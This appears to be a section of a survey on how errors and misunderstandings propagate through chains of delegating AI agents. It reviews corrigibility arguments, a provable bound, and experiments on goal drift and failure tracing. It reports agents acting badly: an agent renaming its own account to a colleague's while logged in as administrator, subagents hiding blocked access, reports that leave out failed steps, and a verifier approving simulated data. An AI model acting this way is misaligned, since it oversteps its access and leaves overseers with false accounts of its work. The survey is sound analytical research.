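A question can also reduce uncertainty without being useful. B may not know whether H prefers red or green apples, but if the shop has only red ones, the answer changes nothing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, although its agent is meant to ask only if the answer should also help it use its tools. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests usefulness directly by giving agents planning problems with some facts missing. A solver computes how much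 each missing fact could change the best decision, which shows whether a question was worth asking without relying on anyone's judgement.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that the value of a question also depends on when an agent asks it. In a delegation chain, it depends on which agent asks, too. Suppose A is 80% sure that H wants to go to Lisbon, and is about to send five subagents to make bookings there. Each booking costs H L if the city is wrong. One question from A would save an expected 0.2 × 5L = L. To a subagent that considers only its own booking, the same question is worth 0.2L. If asking H costs 0.5L, A should ask, but none of the subagents would.

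### Christiano's case for self-correction

Christiano has argued that AI systems can correct many of their own errors. His *Corrigibility* (2017) calls an agent *corrigible* if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. A corrigible agent that inherits a distorted version of someone's preferences still wants the agents it builds to share the person's actual preferences, not the distorted version. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the person would like the approximation to improve.

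Christiano compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path. In the earlier error model, each agent would remove part of the error it inherits. Likewise, he expects groups of agents to try to manage any drift in their values, unless the drift has already destroyed their corrigibility.

The argument works even if A knows little about fruit, because A only has to know that H would want it to correct a mistake. Christiano thinks this is much easier to predict than H's detailed preferences. If A is corrigible, it could tell B, "I think H wants apples, but check the list." Christiano describes the argument as informal and simplified. He also warns that in a framework like cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent that inferred a person's values slightly wrong could end up working against them.

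A can be mistaken about when to ask, a weakness Christiano acknowledges in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. If asking a question is a tenth as bad as making a wrong purchase, A should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. An A that is wrongly 95% sure it should buy apples won't ask, even though it is the one that most needs to. *The Veto Variable* (2026), reviewing work on the off-switch game, notes that an overconfident agent has less reason to defer to a person, and that an agent with the wrong prior about the person may resist correction.

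Agents may also fail to recognise an error they share. Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that developers and their AIs will quickly fix the faults they can see and then have none left to learn from. Gillen compares this to testing a cargo ship on a lake when it has to survive an ocean storm ten years later. The AI could report some of its own flaws, but for most of the important ones it would be guessing about unfamiliar conditions, as its developers are.

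Gillen is concerned with hidden flaws in an AI's goals, but copies of one model could have the same difficulty with a mistake about H. Suppose A and B each misread H's notes 20% of the time, and both conclude from the same note that H wants apples. If H was equally likely to want either fruit and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they are wrong is only 6%. If B repeats three-quarters of A's mistakes, as a copy might, the chance is 17%, only slightly lower than the 20% chance of error without B's check.

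Contrary evidence doesn't always help either. In one of the book searches by Stojanovska and colleagues, the subagent three times came across evidence for the right book, which was published in 2026. It still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the answer.

A subagent that asks good questions may still ask the wrong agent. Anthropic's theorem-proving helpers, for example, took their questions to the lead agent. If B asks A whether H wants apples, and A only repeats its belief, B learns nothing new about H. The question helps if B misread A, or if it prompts A to reread H's note or call H. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the agent monitoring a chain is often another AI agent, and says at least one agent must therefore check an independent source.

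This doesn't refute Christiano's argument for mistakes that H can see. H can complain about the apples, and a corrigible A will accept the correction even if it hadn't noticed the mistake itself. The argument is much weaker for mistakes that H can't see.

### Nayebi's bound

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a bound that covers agents which create other agents. The assistant has five separate goals with decreasing weights: wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, last, do the task. It fails if it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible. Over T rounds,

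P(any failure) ≤ K × (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1)).

K is the bound for one round, and it shrinks as the assistant's learned goals and planning become more accurate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the assistant gives each round relative to the one before.

Because γ is less than 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof also works only if γ is small. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3 at best and proposes clipping rewards if γ is higher. But the theorem's conditions seem to require γ to be below 1/9, because one safety margin can't exceed the fourth-largest weight, yet must be greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the four largest weights. If γ is 0.05 and K is one in a million, the bound is 0.04% for three rounds and 17% for five. For six rounds it is above 100%, so it no longer rules anything out.

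The bound also doesn't measure how errors grow from one agent to the next. Nayebi assumes that every new agent inherits the five goals exactly, and T counts rounds of action rather than handovers.

The theorem also doesn't limit mistakes about what H wants. An assistant that waits for approval, gets it and buys apples hasn't failed in any of the listed ways, even if H wanted something else. The definition of a lie includes false statements that the assistant believes, but it covers only statements about the physical world and the assistant's own observations.

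Nayebi also shows that corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee a good result. In one example, a human approves everything, and a perfectly corrigible assistant leaves them worse off than switching it off would have. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human stops the assistant whenever acting looks worse than stopping. H might stop B on seeing the word "apples", but if B has to get its approval from A, A will approve the apples.

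## Experiments with chains of language models

The book searches by Stojanovska and colleagues come from *Lost in Delegation*, a November 2026 study that is probably the closest thing yet to a direct test of inherited error. The researchers asked language models short lists of factual questions and compared four ways of answering them.

- With *no tools*, one model answered everything from memory.
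- A *single agent* could also search the web and open pages.
- Under *forced delegation*, an orchestrator without web access had to split up the list and send each question to a subagent that could search.
- Under *optional delegation*, the orchestrator could answer a question itself if it thought it knew the answer.

The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. An orchestrator and its subagents always ran on the same model. As usual, the orchestrator sent each subagent only an order and received only its final answer.

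The questions came from four datasets: the release years of books, the ages at which people won Nobel Prizes, countries' economic growth, and the launch years of products that had won a design award. Each dataset had one part about older facts and another about facts too recent for the models to have learned in training. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
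| --- | --- | --- |
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On average, forced delegation matched the single agent on older facts but scored 9 points lower on newer ones, although both used the same models and the same search tool. Across the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21, better in ten and equally well in one. Qwen3 did better with forced delegation in six of its eight combinations, while GPT-5, the strongest of the four models when working alone, had the largest losses on newer facts.

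### How a novel became a song

The prompts for the book searches listed five titles and asked for their release years, without saying they were books. The orchestrator also had standing instructions to make each question self-contained, which may be why it often added what kind of work it took the title to be. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 did this for up to 98% of the older books, and 93% of these additions were right. It also added such details for new books, but only 6% were right under forced delegation and 4% under optional delegation. A book that came out after a model's training can't be in its training data, but a song or film with the same title may well be.

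Abby Jimenez's novel *The Night We Met* came out in 2026. GPT-5, as orchestrator, told a subagent to find the release year of the band Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song.

This is the same failure as in the apple errand, but with real agents. The user wanted the novel's year, the orchestrator believed that the user wanted the song's, and the subagent did exactly what the orchestrator asked. The orchestrator's guess wasn't unreasonable, because the other four titles on the list were also too new for GPT-5 to recognise. Only the subagent could search, but it never saw the user's list. It would have been safer for the orchestrator to leave the kind of work unspecified and let the subagent find out.

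Single agents also made wrong guesses, but these caused fewer errors. When Claude worked alone and added the kind of work to its first search for a new book, the addition was always wrong, but Claude still got 90% of the new books right. It could compare the search results with the user's own words and try again. Under forced delegation, its additions were also always wrong, and it got 81% right.

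A subagent can sometimes see that something is wrong, like the one that kept coming across the novel *The Calamity Club* and still guessed the wrong year. But its order was for a film, so the novel was irrelevant to the order. A subagent that cared only about the order had no reason to mention the novel, while one that cared about the user's question would at least have mentioned it in its answer.

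An agent may find the relevant evidence and still not act on it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed agents' correct work for later problems. The stronger models often recovered the evidence that supported the work and then damaged it anyway.

Forbidding orchestrators to guess would also prevent helpful guesses. In another search, the orchestrator added that *Sebring* was by Kristen Ashley, which helped the subagent find the right book. An orchestrator could instead pass on the user's exact words and mark its own guess as a guess: "The user wants the release year of 'The Night We Met', which I think is a song." Stojanovska and colleagues didn't test this.

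### How much of the loss was inherited error

Wrong guesses about the user's meaning can't explain the whole gap, so the subagents must have been losing accuracy in other ways too. GPT-5's accuracy on new books fell from 0.91 alone to 0.60 under forced delegation, but its accuracy on recent economic growth fell from 0.89 to 0.35, even though a request for a named country's growth rate in a named year is hard to misunderstand.

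One problem was that subagents didn't always report failures. Websites often block automated visitors. A single agent sees that it has been blocked and can look elsewhere, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent reports it. When a page blocked access, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation. In one search, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website. The site blocked the subagent, but the subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way.

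Stojanovska and colleagues then told subagents to report every page they couldn't open. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates under forced delegation rose from 0.35 to 0.44, still less than half its accuracy when working alone. For gpt-oss, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64.

Orchestrators also occasionally rejected correct answers. In one case, a subagent correctly dated *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator dated it to 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators disputed well under 1% of correct answers, though they quite often sent out the same question again after getting a correct answer.

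The study counts wrong additions and wrong answers separately, so we can't tell what share of the lost accuracy came from inherited error. It shows that the error happens, and that one common cause is an orchestrator filling a gap in its knowledge with something familiar. It gives little evidence of how often this would happen with richer requests, since every question had a single correct answer that anyone could look up. It also tested only one handover and only 100 new books. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may guess less readily, but any model will still lack information about books published after its training cutoff.

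No agent in these experiments could ask the user anything. Asking "Do you mean the song?" would have been enough to correct the search for *The Night We Met*.

### Asking questions at the handover

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a system in which a small language model reads each message between agents. If something looks wrong, the model sends a short question to the sender or the receiver before the work continues.

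The researchers first annotated messages from 824 logs of multi-agent runs and sorted the errors into four types. In 37% of the errors, the message contained a wrong or garbled result, and in 29% it left out something the receiver needed. In 27%, the agents used the same name or pronoun for different things. A novel mistaken for a song would presumably belong to this type. In the remaining 7%, a task went to an agent without the right skills.

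They trained the small model in two stages. It first learned to copy a stronger model's decisions about when to ask a question, whom to ask and what to say. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for questions that resolved the issue immediately and for correct final answers, and penalised it for asking too often.

Adding AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems raised their average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points across five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The agents in all four systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. In one system, average accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.5%. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead of the small model, the gains were 4.4 to 4.7 points, and the paper's headline figure of 4.69% comes from this version.

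However, the small model was much cheaper. On one mathematics benchmark it added 5% to the cost and 8% to the running time, while GPT-5 added 34% and 29%. The small model added less than 10% to the cost on every benchmark, but as much as 19% to the running time on some.

How much the questions helped depended heavily on which model asked them. In one of the systems, using GPT-4o-mini itself as the questioner raised average accuracy by only 1.1 points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-5. This fits the earlier concern that a copy of a model tends to miss that model's mistakes. But the small model, which was not obviously stronger than GPT-4o-mini, raised accuracy by 3.3 points in the same system. Before reinforcement learning, it had raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, so most of its usefulness came from practice at deciding what was worth asking.

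AgentAsk did best with missing details, where about 83% of its questions were not followed by a second one, compared with 58% for confusion about what a word referred to. These percentages don't measure whether the agents reached the right answer.

The experiment tested whether agents understood each other. It did not test whether they understood a user, because a benchmark problem in mathematics states everything the solver needs and no questions went to a person. In the fruit errand, AgentAsk could catch B mistaking the product number for apples, or A forgetting to say how many to buy.

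AgentAsk might sometimes catch A's mistake about H as well, because it sees the user's request, or the part of it that the agents are working on, next to each message. If H's note says "oranges" and A's order says "apples", AgentAsk could ask A about the difference. But if H wrote "apples" by mistake, or never mentioned fruit, nothing in the note would conflict with the order.

### The telephone game

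Longer chains are easier to study when researchers don't have to find out what a user wants, so most experiments pass a text from model to model and compare the output with the original, as in the children's game of telephone.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps. Every agent in a chain received the previous agent's text and the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They used six models and 20 texts by human writers, and ran each combination of model, text and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. At every step they measured the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and *toxicity*, meaning how rude or disrespectful it was.

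They found that texts drifted towards certain values, which they call *attractors*. To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line to the results:

value at the end = I + s × value at the start.

Suppose I is 400 characters and s is 0.2. After 50 steps, a text of 1,000 characters becomes 600 characters long, and a text of 100 characters becomes 420. After another 50 steps, they are 520 and 484 characters long. Both lengths are approaching the attractor, I/(1 − s) = 500 characters. The smaller s is, the less the starting text matters and the stronger the attractor is. The researchers found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and measure.

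So the changes levelled off, but at a point that depended on the model and the instruction. H's hotel budget drifted towards the usual €500 in the same way. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost nothing. A complaint can lose information as it becomes more polite. If H writes that apples are disgusting and the tenth agent reads that H slightly prefers other fruit, the agent may decide that apples are acceptable.

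Tighter instructions weakened the pull, which was weakest when agents had to rephrase the text and strongest when they could continue it as they liked. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's choice of words more random, strengthened the pull under the tighter instructions.

Results after the first step did not always predict results later in the chain. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3 model after one step, but by the ninth step the Llama texts were much less toxic. A developer who tested only one step would therefore have chosen the more toxic model for a long chain.

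### Losing the facts

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether facts survive repeated translation. Small models translated English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, for 100 rounds. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each new English version into single claims and checked them against the original. This check can detect lost facts even when a text keeps its length and tone.

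One of the texts, translated repeatedly through Thai, was a news report about a lorry driver fined because his load fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car. By the tenth round, the fine had gone to a bus. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving compensation because a rock had hit it, and by the hundredth, a small car was getting the money. Each version is coherent as news, and a reader who saw only the last one would have no reason to doubt it.

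The loss depended heavily on the language. French, German and Dutch preserved most of the facts for a long time, and Thai preserved the fewest. In the hardest chains, two models shared the work, and each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order before returning to English. Only 5.4% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds, and 4% did after 100.

Ten of those rounds make fifty translations. The simplest model of a chain, with 95% success at each step, gave an 8% chance of success after fifty steps. The hardest translation chains came close to that, as if each claim had about a 94% chance of surviving each translation. The error then levelled off only because almost all the claims had already been lost.

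Two changes helped a lot. With the temperature close to zero and French as the other language, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Presumably the model had reached a wording that stayed the same after each further round of translation. The model also kept more of the facts when the prompt gave stricter instructions to preserve the meaning. The tests of both changes used only 30 news articles and one model.

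Adding a different model didn't reliably help. When Llama and Mistral shared the translations through French, they lost more than either did alone. Through Thai, the pair did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone.

The researchers also ran rephrasing chains, in which the models had to keep the full meaning of the text. Even after 100 rounds, the loss of facts showed no clear sign of levelling off. Perez and colleagues had found that rephrasing changed a text's tone relatively little, so a steady tone is no evidence that the facts are intact.

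Both studies measured how faithfully a text was preserved. Neither included a user who wanted something from the texts, so the experiments can't show whether the lost details would have mattered to one. The translation models were also very small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and current models would surely do far better at the same task.

### Documents that pass through many edits

Stronger models can still ruin a document if they edit it often enough. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Microsoft researchers had 19 models make long series of edits to real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation.

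The researchers paired every edit with another that undid it. In one case, a model had to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original accounts. The model made each edit in a new session, where it saw only the current files and the new instruction. The researchers wrote a program for each field to compare the result with the original. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

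After 20 edits, the three best models had lost about a quarter of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 81%, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73% and GPT-5.4 kept 72%. Across all 19 models, the average kept was about half.

The researchers extended some series to 100 edits. The table compares GPT-5.4's results with a forecast that assumes every later pair of edits would keep 94.3% of the remaining content, as its first pair did.

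| Edits | Content GPT-5.4 kept | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| 20 | 72.9% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 66.2% | 23.1% |
| 100 | 58.7% | 5.3% |

The loss slowed much more than forecast but never stopped, probably partly because some documents and edits are harder than others, as with the clear and vague requests in the earlier model. The researchers count a failure as critical if a pair of edits causes a loss of at least 10 percentage points, and such failures made up about 80% of the total loss. Of GPT-5.4's runs, 13.9% had a critical failure in the first pair of edits. If every pair carried the same risk, 78% of the runs would have had one by the twentieth edit. Only 55% did, so the failures were concentrated in certain runs.

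The series of 100 edits also repeated the same tasks many times, and a model that handles an edit well once will probably do so again. A chain with new tasks throughout might continue to lose content at a faster rate.

Scores after a few edits were again a poor guide to scores after many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits, but 48% and 64% after 20.

Shorter documents lost less. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of the content in documents of about 1,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that models read, but only 60% in documents ten times as long. Removing irrelevant files raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving it tools to read and write files and run code lowered the original score slightly, to 68.3%, though the researchers built only basic tools. The subject mattered most, and in Python code 17 of the 19 models preserved practically everything.

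Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors. Those errors are harder to spot, since a wrong number is less obvious than a missing page. Still, models have improved quickly. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, kept only 15% of the content after 20 edits.

This experiment, too, measured how accurately a text was preserved. The user stated each edit clearly and instructed every model directly, so no agent could pass on a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. But agents often keep notes for later agents. If A records H's tastes and allergies in a file that every subagent updates, the updates could damage it in the same way, and later subagents would have no other record of what H wants.

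### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

In the last kind of experiment, one agent passes a half-finished task to the next. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage an imaginary investment fund with instructions to maximise profit. Stakeholders kept sending messages urging them to reduce emissions instead, and no investment served both goals. The researchers scored *drift* from 0 to 1. A fund with a quarter of its money in green shares and the rest in profitable ones scores 0.25.

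GPT-4o-mini drifted under the pressure during a 30-step run. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift. The researchers then gave these newer models the transcript of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, with the instruction to maximise profit still at the top, and had them continue for ten more steps.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the pressure when they started from scratch, but now they mostly drifted further than GPT-4o-mini had. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before acting did better. They usually recognised the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to zero drift.

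This resembles the case where a subagent inherits the whole conversation. The new agent has the principal's words and also a long record of another agent ignoring them. Some models were influenced more by the record than by the principal's words. Hu's experiments with outdated conclusions showed a similar danger in passing on everything.

A clearer instruction helped GPT-5-mini considerably. It often fell short when told only to maximise profit, but consistently succeeded when also told to use the entire budget, including shares the fund already owned. It may have interpreted the original goal as covering only new investments. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all.

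In a second version of the task, the fund had to minimise emissions until it passed a certain threshold and then switch to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first 32 steps and the first ten after the switch, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models correctly identified profit as the new goal and bought profitable shares with new money. But they kept the green shares, and only GPT-5.1 reliably got back to zero drift within ten steps. When the first phase lasted 16 steps instead of 32, most models drifted less.

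The problem was much smaller in a simulated emergency room, where the instruction was to see insured patients first and the pressure was to see the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still showed much drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure. The researchers think drift was smaller mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, though the models' own leanings may also have contributed.

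Of the experiments with longer tasks, this one comes closest to measuring what a principal wants, because the score depends on a goal that someone set. But the goal was written down throughout, so the models more often failed to follow it than to understand it. GPT-4o-mini had also drifted under pressure rather than by mistake. Each run had only one takeover, so the results can't show whether a third or fourth agent would have drifted further or recovered.

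Menon and colleagues also tested how models respond when the principal's goal changes. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote the original instruction to ask for low emissions, without sending any message about the change. This is like H crossing out "apples" on the note after A has already read it. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting switched reliably.

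## Failure records and working rules of deployed agent systems

Experiments on delegation usually start with a known text or goal and measure how much of it is left at the end of the chain. With records of failed runs, researchers can instead trace a wrong answer back to the step where the first error occurred. This gives a rough idea of how often agents fail because they passed on the wrong request rather than for some other reason.

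### Tracing failures back to their start

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs in this way, all but seven of them from two systems. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and an agent that uses the command line. In CaptainAgent, a manager puts together a team of experts for each question. The tasks were benchmark questions and programming jobs, so no run served a real customer.

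The researchers defined the *origin* of a failure as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final result. They had a separate copy of Claude read each run in full and fill in a form with 38 fields. These covered where the origin was, each later point where agents reused the faulty belief or plan, what evidence contradicted it, and whether anyone noticed.

Mistakes tended to enter early, typically 18% of the way through a run. A median of five recorded hops separated the origin from the visible failure. A hop is any reuse of the faulty belief, including by the agent that formed it, so five hops can involve fewer than five handovers. On the most common path, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and the system then acted on it.

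Most of these beliefs were about the world, not about what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues give an example of this kind of failure from another collection of runs. An agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent understood its task but wrongly believed that it had asked Alex.

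In ten of the 95 runs, however, the team worked on the wrong task from the start. All ten were CaptainAgent runs in which the manager gave its experts a garbled or substituted version of the question, and the experts never saw the original. These runs make up 17% of CaptainAgent's failures and about one in nine of all the failures traced. Wang and colleagues report that 20% of CaptainAgent's failures began at the outset, but that figure includes two runs with other causes.

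These runs closely resemble the apple errand. In eight of the ten, the system also checked the answer and wrongly approved it. A verifier that knows only the manager's version of a question can confirm that an answer fits that version, but can't notice that the user asked something else.

These figures don't show what the manager believed. It may have misunderstood the question and passed its misunderstanding on to the experts. Or it may have understood the question but copied it badly, like an A that knows H wants oranges but types "apples". The user gets a wrong answer either way, but a manager that had understood the question would be more likely to notice that the answer was wrong.

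The two main systems failed in quite different ways.

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed runs traced | 29 | 59 |
| Went wrong at the outset | 0% | 20% |
| Began when an agent made something up | 7% | 39% |
| Contained evidence against the mistake | 90% | 64% |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
| Median steps from origin to failure | 18 | 5 |

### Evidence that nobody used

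In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

Noticing problems didn't help much either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but another agent caught the erring agent's mistake in only three of those. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. No response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble.

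These figures make agents look worse at correcting themselves than they are, because both collections contain only failed runs. If agents fix a mistake, the run will probably succeed and never enter the collection. Even so, some of the failed runs include repairs. People had already marked a decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs from the two main systems, and in 11 of them they chose an earlier step than Claude did. In most of those 11, the agents had repaired the earlier mistake, and a different one ruined the run. So we can't use the study to estimate what share of an inherited error usually survives each handover.

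The tracing itself is also open to doubt. Wang and colleagues had no people check Claude's forms, although the step Claude identified as the origin was within one step of the human labellers' choice in 59% of the 88 runs. Claude chose an earlier step than the labellers in 37 runs. This is less worrying, because the labellers were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude was looking for where the mistake began.

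A technical fault complicates the Magentic-One results. In 55% of the traced runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The agents in those runs had no further chance to correct themselves.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by also looking at successes. It sorted the errors in 3,211 failed debates between language models and compared those debates with 500 that ended in the right answer. In these debates, each agent answers on its own, reads the others' answers, and then answers again.

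Even among the successful debates, 91% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. But a wrong framing of the problem persisted in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones, and agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a debate that ends in the wrong answer must have left some error uncorrected. Still, the equal rates of reasoning errors suggest that correcting mistakes matters more than avoiding every one.

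A debate also differs from a delegation chain because the agents discuss a shared question and none of them depends on another's orders. A wrong framing can still survive a debate. Agents that had agreed too early were 1.6 times as likely as usual to ignore a later correction. Teams of a single model made fewer communication errors than mixed teams but failed to recover more often, perhaps because copies of a model have the same blind spots.

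The debates don't show how often agents misread a request. Pitre and colleagues group misunderstandings of the task with mistakes in reasoning. A wrong framing could also mean either that agents misunderstood the question or that they understood it but approached it badly.

### When the request gets through but the details don't

Agents can also fail at a task even when they understand the user perfectly. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent has its own memory and can use only its own department's systems, so it has to ask the other agents for everything else. The 300 tasks include handling customer complaints, updating staff records and approving purchases. The best of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53%.

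Yu et al. found three recurring faults in how the agents delegated. Some agents never handed over work that belonged to a colleague, some handed it over without the necessary information, and some handed it over too early. In one case of the third fault, an agent told a tester to change a file on a *branch* (a separate working copy of the code) that didn't exist yet.

None of these is a misread request, partly because the researchers made sure that each operational task's instructions contained every value the agents needed. Perhaps the closest to a misreading was when some agents mistook a pronoun in an instruction for the name of a team or channel.

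The missing details resemble A asking for "citrus fruit" when it knows that H wants oranges. Nobody has a false belief, but the message omits information the recipient needs. In one case, an agent asked a specialist to work on an article without sending the text. The specialist rightly asked for it, but the first agent's process ended without supplying it. Several of the models of when an agent should ask for clarification assume that someone will answer, but in a deployed system the agent that gave the order may already have stopped.

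Part of a request can also disappear when an agent reports back. In another task, GPT-5.4 had to send an email, create an event in Alice's calendar and pass on some further work. It used Alice's email address instead of the calendar's name, got an error that no such calendar existed, and didn't try again. Its final report listed the email and the work it had passed on but left out the event, so anyone relying on the report couldn't have told that the event was missing.

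For tasks with several stages, Yu and colleagues measured how many were still entirely correct after each stage. The table covers the three-stage tasks.

| Correct so far | Operational tasks | Approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After stage 1 | 77.3% | 61.4% |
| After stage 2 | 61.4% | 30.1% |
| After stage 3 | 24.5% | 22.3% |

The simplest model of a chain assumes that every stage is as reliable as the first. It predicts that 46% of the operational tasks and 23% of the approvals will be correct at the end. The prediction is far too high for the operational tasks. It is nearly right for the approvals, but only by coincidence, because their stages were not equally reliable. Of the approvals that were correct after the first stage, 49% were still correct after the second, and 74% of those were still correct after the third. The operational tasks failed mostly at the last stage, where only 40%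 of the tasks that were still correct were completed correctly. That stage often required an agent to combine earlier results, do its own part and hand the rest to the right colleague.

An agent that does better on individual stages doesn't necessarily help a chain complete more tasks. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models passed 57% of the individual stages of the operational tasks and completed 15% of the whole tasks, while the smaller one passed 53% and completed 23%. In one example, the larger model correctly sent an email and created a calendar event, then tried to update an article itself, although that was a colleague's job and it didn't have the tools for it.

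### Whom a subagent is told to serve

Developers tell agents whose wishes to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its mainline models. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training.

Claude's principals are Anthropic, the *operators* who build products with Claude, and the *users* who talk to Claude through those products. If one copy of Claude directs others as subagents, it counts as the operator, the user, or both for each subagent. Whatever the subagents send back counts as information, not instructions.

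In the fruit errand, B works for A. The passage on subagents makes the orchestrator the subagent's principal and doesn't mention the person at the head of the chain. Claude is generally supposed to find "the most plausible interpretation" of what its principals want, so if B knows nothing about H and buys the apples A ordered, it is doing what the constitution asks.

This is close to a belief-relative definition but differs in two ways. First, B's interpretation must be plausible and its assumptions reasonable, so a careless guess isn't enough. This brings the standard closer to the evidence-relative definition, which still allows B to act on A's mistake.

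The second is that Claude should look beyond the immediate request to the principal's final goals. In one of the constitution's examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug, and Claude notices others. The user probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out the other bugs but not necessarily fix them.

In the errand, this gives B an option besides obeying, overriding or asking. If B has H's old shopping list, it can tell A that the list says "oranges" and leave the decision to A. This takes little effort and helps if A forgot the list, but it depends on A responding sensibly. In the earlier calculation where B had strong evidence of its own, there was still a 69% probability that H wanted oranges after A ordered apples. So if A ignores B's report and B then obeys, H gets the wrong fruit 69% of the time.

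The constitution leans towards obeying after an objection. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to do it the user's way. Askell and colleagues base this on the right of operators to make reasonable product decisions and of users to make decisions about their own lives. That reasoning fits an AI orchestrator like A less well, because H's taste in fruit is part of H's life, not A's, and A has no comparable right to be wrong about it. A better reason for B to obey A is that A may know something B doesn't.

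Claude should also ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. This would have helped if A had written "get the usual fruit". But "buy apples" is clear, and an order based on a mistake can be as clear as any other.

Some of the constitution's limits don't depend on what A wants. Claude should put safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness, give an operator less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do, and care about the wellbeing of people who aren't its principals. So if B knows H is allergic to nuts, it shouldn't bring H nuts just because A asked for them. But these rules can't protect H if B doesn't know about the allergy.

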